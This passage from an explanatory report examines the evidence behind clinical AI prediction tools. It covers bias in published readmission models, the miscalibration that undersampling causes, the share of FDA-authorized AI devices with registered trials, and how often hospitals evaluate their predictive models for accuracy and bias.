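A well-reported study can still have poor methods. For example, an article may state that the researchers excluded every patient with a missing blood test, which at least lets readers discover the problem. The reviewers used a separate tool, PROBAST, to judge whether each study's design and analysis were likely to give misleading results, and they rated 68 of the 106 studies they assessed as being at high risk of bias.

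Some items on an auditor's list may reward a harmful practice. Askar and colleagues list failure to handle class imbalance among the most common weaknesses they found. Class imbalance means that far fewer patients have the event than don't, which is normal in a hospital. Of the 32 studies that addressed it, 19 used undersampling, which discards some patients without the event to bring the two groups closer in size.

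Suppose 12.4% of patients are readmitted, the median rate in the readmission studies. Developers keep all the readmitted patients in the training data and discard enough of the others to make the two groups the same size. This multiplies the odds of readmission in the training data by 0.876 / 0.124, or about 7. A model trained on these patients will tend to give someone with a true risk of 12.4% a predicted risk of 50%, and someone with a true risk of 5% a predicted risk of 27%. The order of patients by predicted risk may not change, so the AUC can be as high as before.

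Developers can correct the inflated risks by recalibrating the model on patients with the normal readmission rate. Few studies include calibration, which suggests that many developers might skip this step. If they do, a model that passes the class imbalance item could give a doctor much less accurate risk estimates than one that fails it.

These reviews also cover different models from the audit of Epic's briefs. Hospitals were already using all 12 of Epic's models, but only 5% of the models that Askar and colleagues found had reached clinical practice, so the published literature is mostly about models that clinicians don't use.

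### Public summaries of FDA-authorized devices

The FDA publishes a summary for each device it authorizes, so researchers can audit the summaries without a vendor's permission. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in August 2026, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues examined every AI device the FDA had authorized up to 5 December 2025. They collected trial registration numbers from the summaries and searched a database of medical research for articles about the devices.

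Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) had a link to a registered trial. Twelve had results on the trial register, and twelve had a peer-reviewed article. In three cases, the trial's main purpose was to measure an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission.

Most of these devices are imaging tools, which makes the 2.5% a poor guide to hospital alerts. The figures by specialty differ enormously:

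| Specialty | Share of devices with a linked trial | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 14.8% | 13 of 88 |
| Neurology | 9.7% | 6 of 62 |
| Cardiovascular | 9.5% | 12 of 126 |
| Radiology | 0.3% | 3 of 1,059 |
| Anaesthesiology | 0% | 0 of 22 |

Outside radiology, 31 of 298 devices (about 10%) had a linked trial, which is still low but four times the headline figure. Unlike a radiologist, who can compare the software's reading with the image, a nurse with a sepsis alert has no image to check. The count leaves out software that hospitals use without FDA authorization, as they did with Epic's sepsis model.

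The paper's title claims more than its method can support. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers may have run tests they never published, that some FDA summaries were not fully accessible, and that they did not search systematically for unregistered studies. A trial that began after authorization would also be easy to miss, because the FDA's summary describes the evidence available when the device was authorized. The paper may also overcount prospective trials, since it calls the 34 trials prospective but lists four as retrospective in its own breakdown. "No registered trial found" is a safer description of the other 1,323 devices than "untested".

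Audit results vary widely with the kind of evidence counted. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports on an analysis of 903 devices, 505 of which (56%) had a clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. About 8% of 691 devices cleared up to 2023 had summaries with data from a prospective study. These figures are compatible with the 2.5% because manufacturers often test a device on data from past patients, much less often on new patients, and rarely in a publicly registered trial.

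The summaries of the 691 devices also often leave out basic figures. Only 24% gave a sensitivity and 22% a specificity. About 53% did not give the size of the training sample, and about 96% had no demographic information. A clinician whose hospital uses an authorized device should still look up the summary, but she shouldn't expect it to include a positive predictive value for her ward.

### How many hospitals run their own checks

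Gaps in a vendor's document matter less if the hospital has measured the software's performance itself. The main evidence on whether hospitals do this comes from the American Hospital Association's annual information technology survey. Nong and colleagues (2025, *Health Affairs*) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the 2023 survey. According to the University of Minnesota, about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those hospitals evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

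A federal analysis of the same survey gives higher figures for 2023, because it also counts hospitals that had evaluated only some or a few of their models. Chang and colleagues report both versions, along with results for 2024. All the percentages are shares of hospitals that used predictive software:

| Hospitals that had evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
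| At least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| At least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models after introduction | Not asked | 58% |
| At least a few models after introduction | Not asked | 79% |

The 61% and 44% from Nong and colleagues are close to the "all or most" figures, so the fair comparison for 2024 is with 71% and 57%. Comparing 61% with 82% would wrongly suggest a rapid improvement. The number of hospitals doing any evaluation barely changed, but those hospitals evaluated more of their models.

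For a nurse who wants to know about a particular sepsis alert, "all or most" is the more useful version, because a hospital that has evaluated only a few of its models may not have evaluated that one. She has some reason for optimism. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* notes that hospitals using models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to report local evaluation than those using models for billing or outpatient follow-up.

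The survey question is also loosely worded. The form for the following year, the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), asks what share of models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". It gives sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy. A hospital could answer "all models" if a sister hospital 50 miles away had done the testing. That would not be local validation, which matters because version 1 of Epic's sepsis model performed very differently at hospitals in the same network. The question doesn't ask when the evaluation was done, what it found, or whether anyone changed the alert threshold as a result.

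Nobody checks the hospitals' survey answers. In 2024, 15% of respondents answered "don't know" about evaluation for accuracy, 21% about evaluation for bias and 18% about monitoring after introduction. Only about 3% said that nobody had evaluated any model for accuracy. Some of the "don't know" hospitals may have evaluated or monitored their models without the respondent knowing. The survey goes to an information technology expert, but hospitals more often made a special committee (66%) or department leaders (60%) accountable for evaluation than their IT staff (41%). A nurse might get a better answer by asking the committee.

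Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, used a later wave of the survey and found that 69% of 2,203 hospitals used predictive models in 2025. This is not directly comparable with the 71% reported for 2024, which covered only models built into the health record and excluded hospitals that answered "don't know". The 2025 figure includes separate software and counts "don't know" as not using a model. Richwine and colleagues do not report how many hospitals evaluated their models, although the 2025 form included that question.

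Hospitals least able to test a model are also the least likely to have done so. Nong and colleagues found, according to Healthcare Dive, that hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they had high operating margins, had developed their own models or belonged to a larger system. A small independent hospital that buys a finished model therefore depends most on the vendor's document, but in 2021 two-thirds of Epic's briefs did not describe any test outside the place where the model was built.
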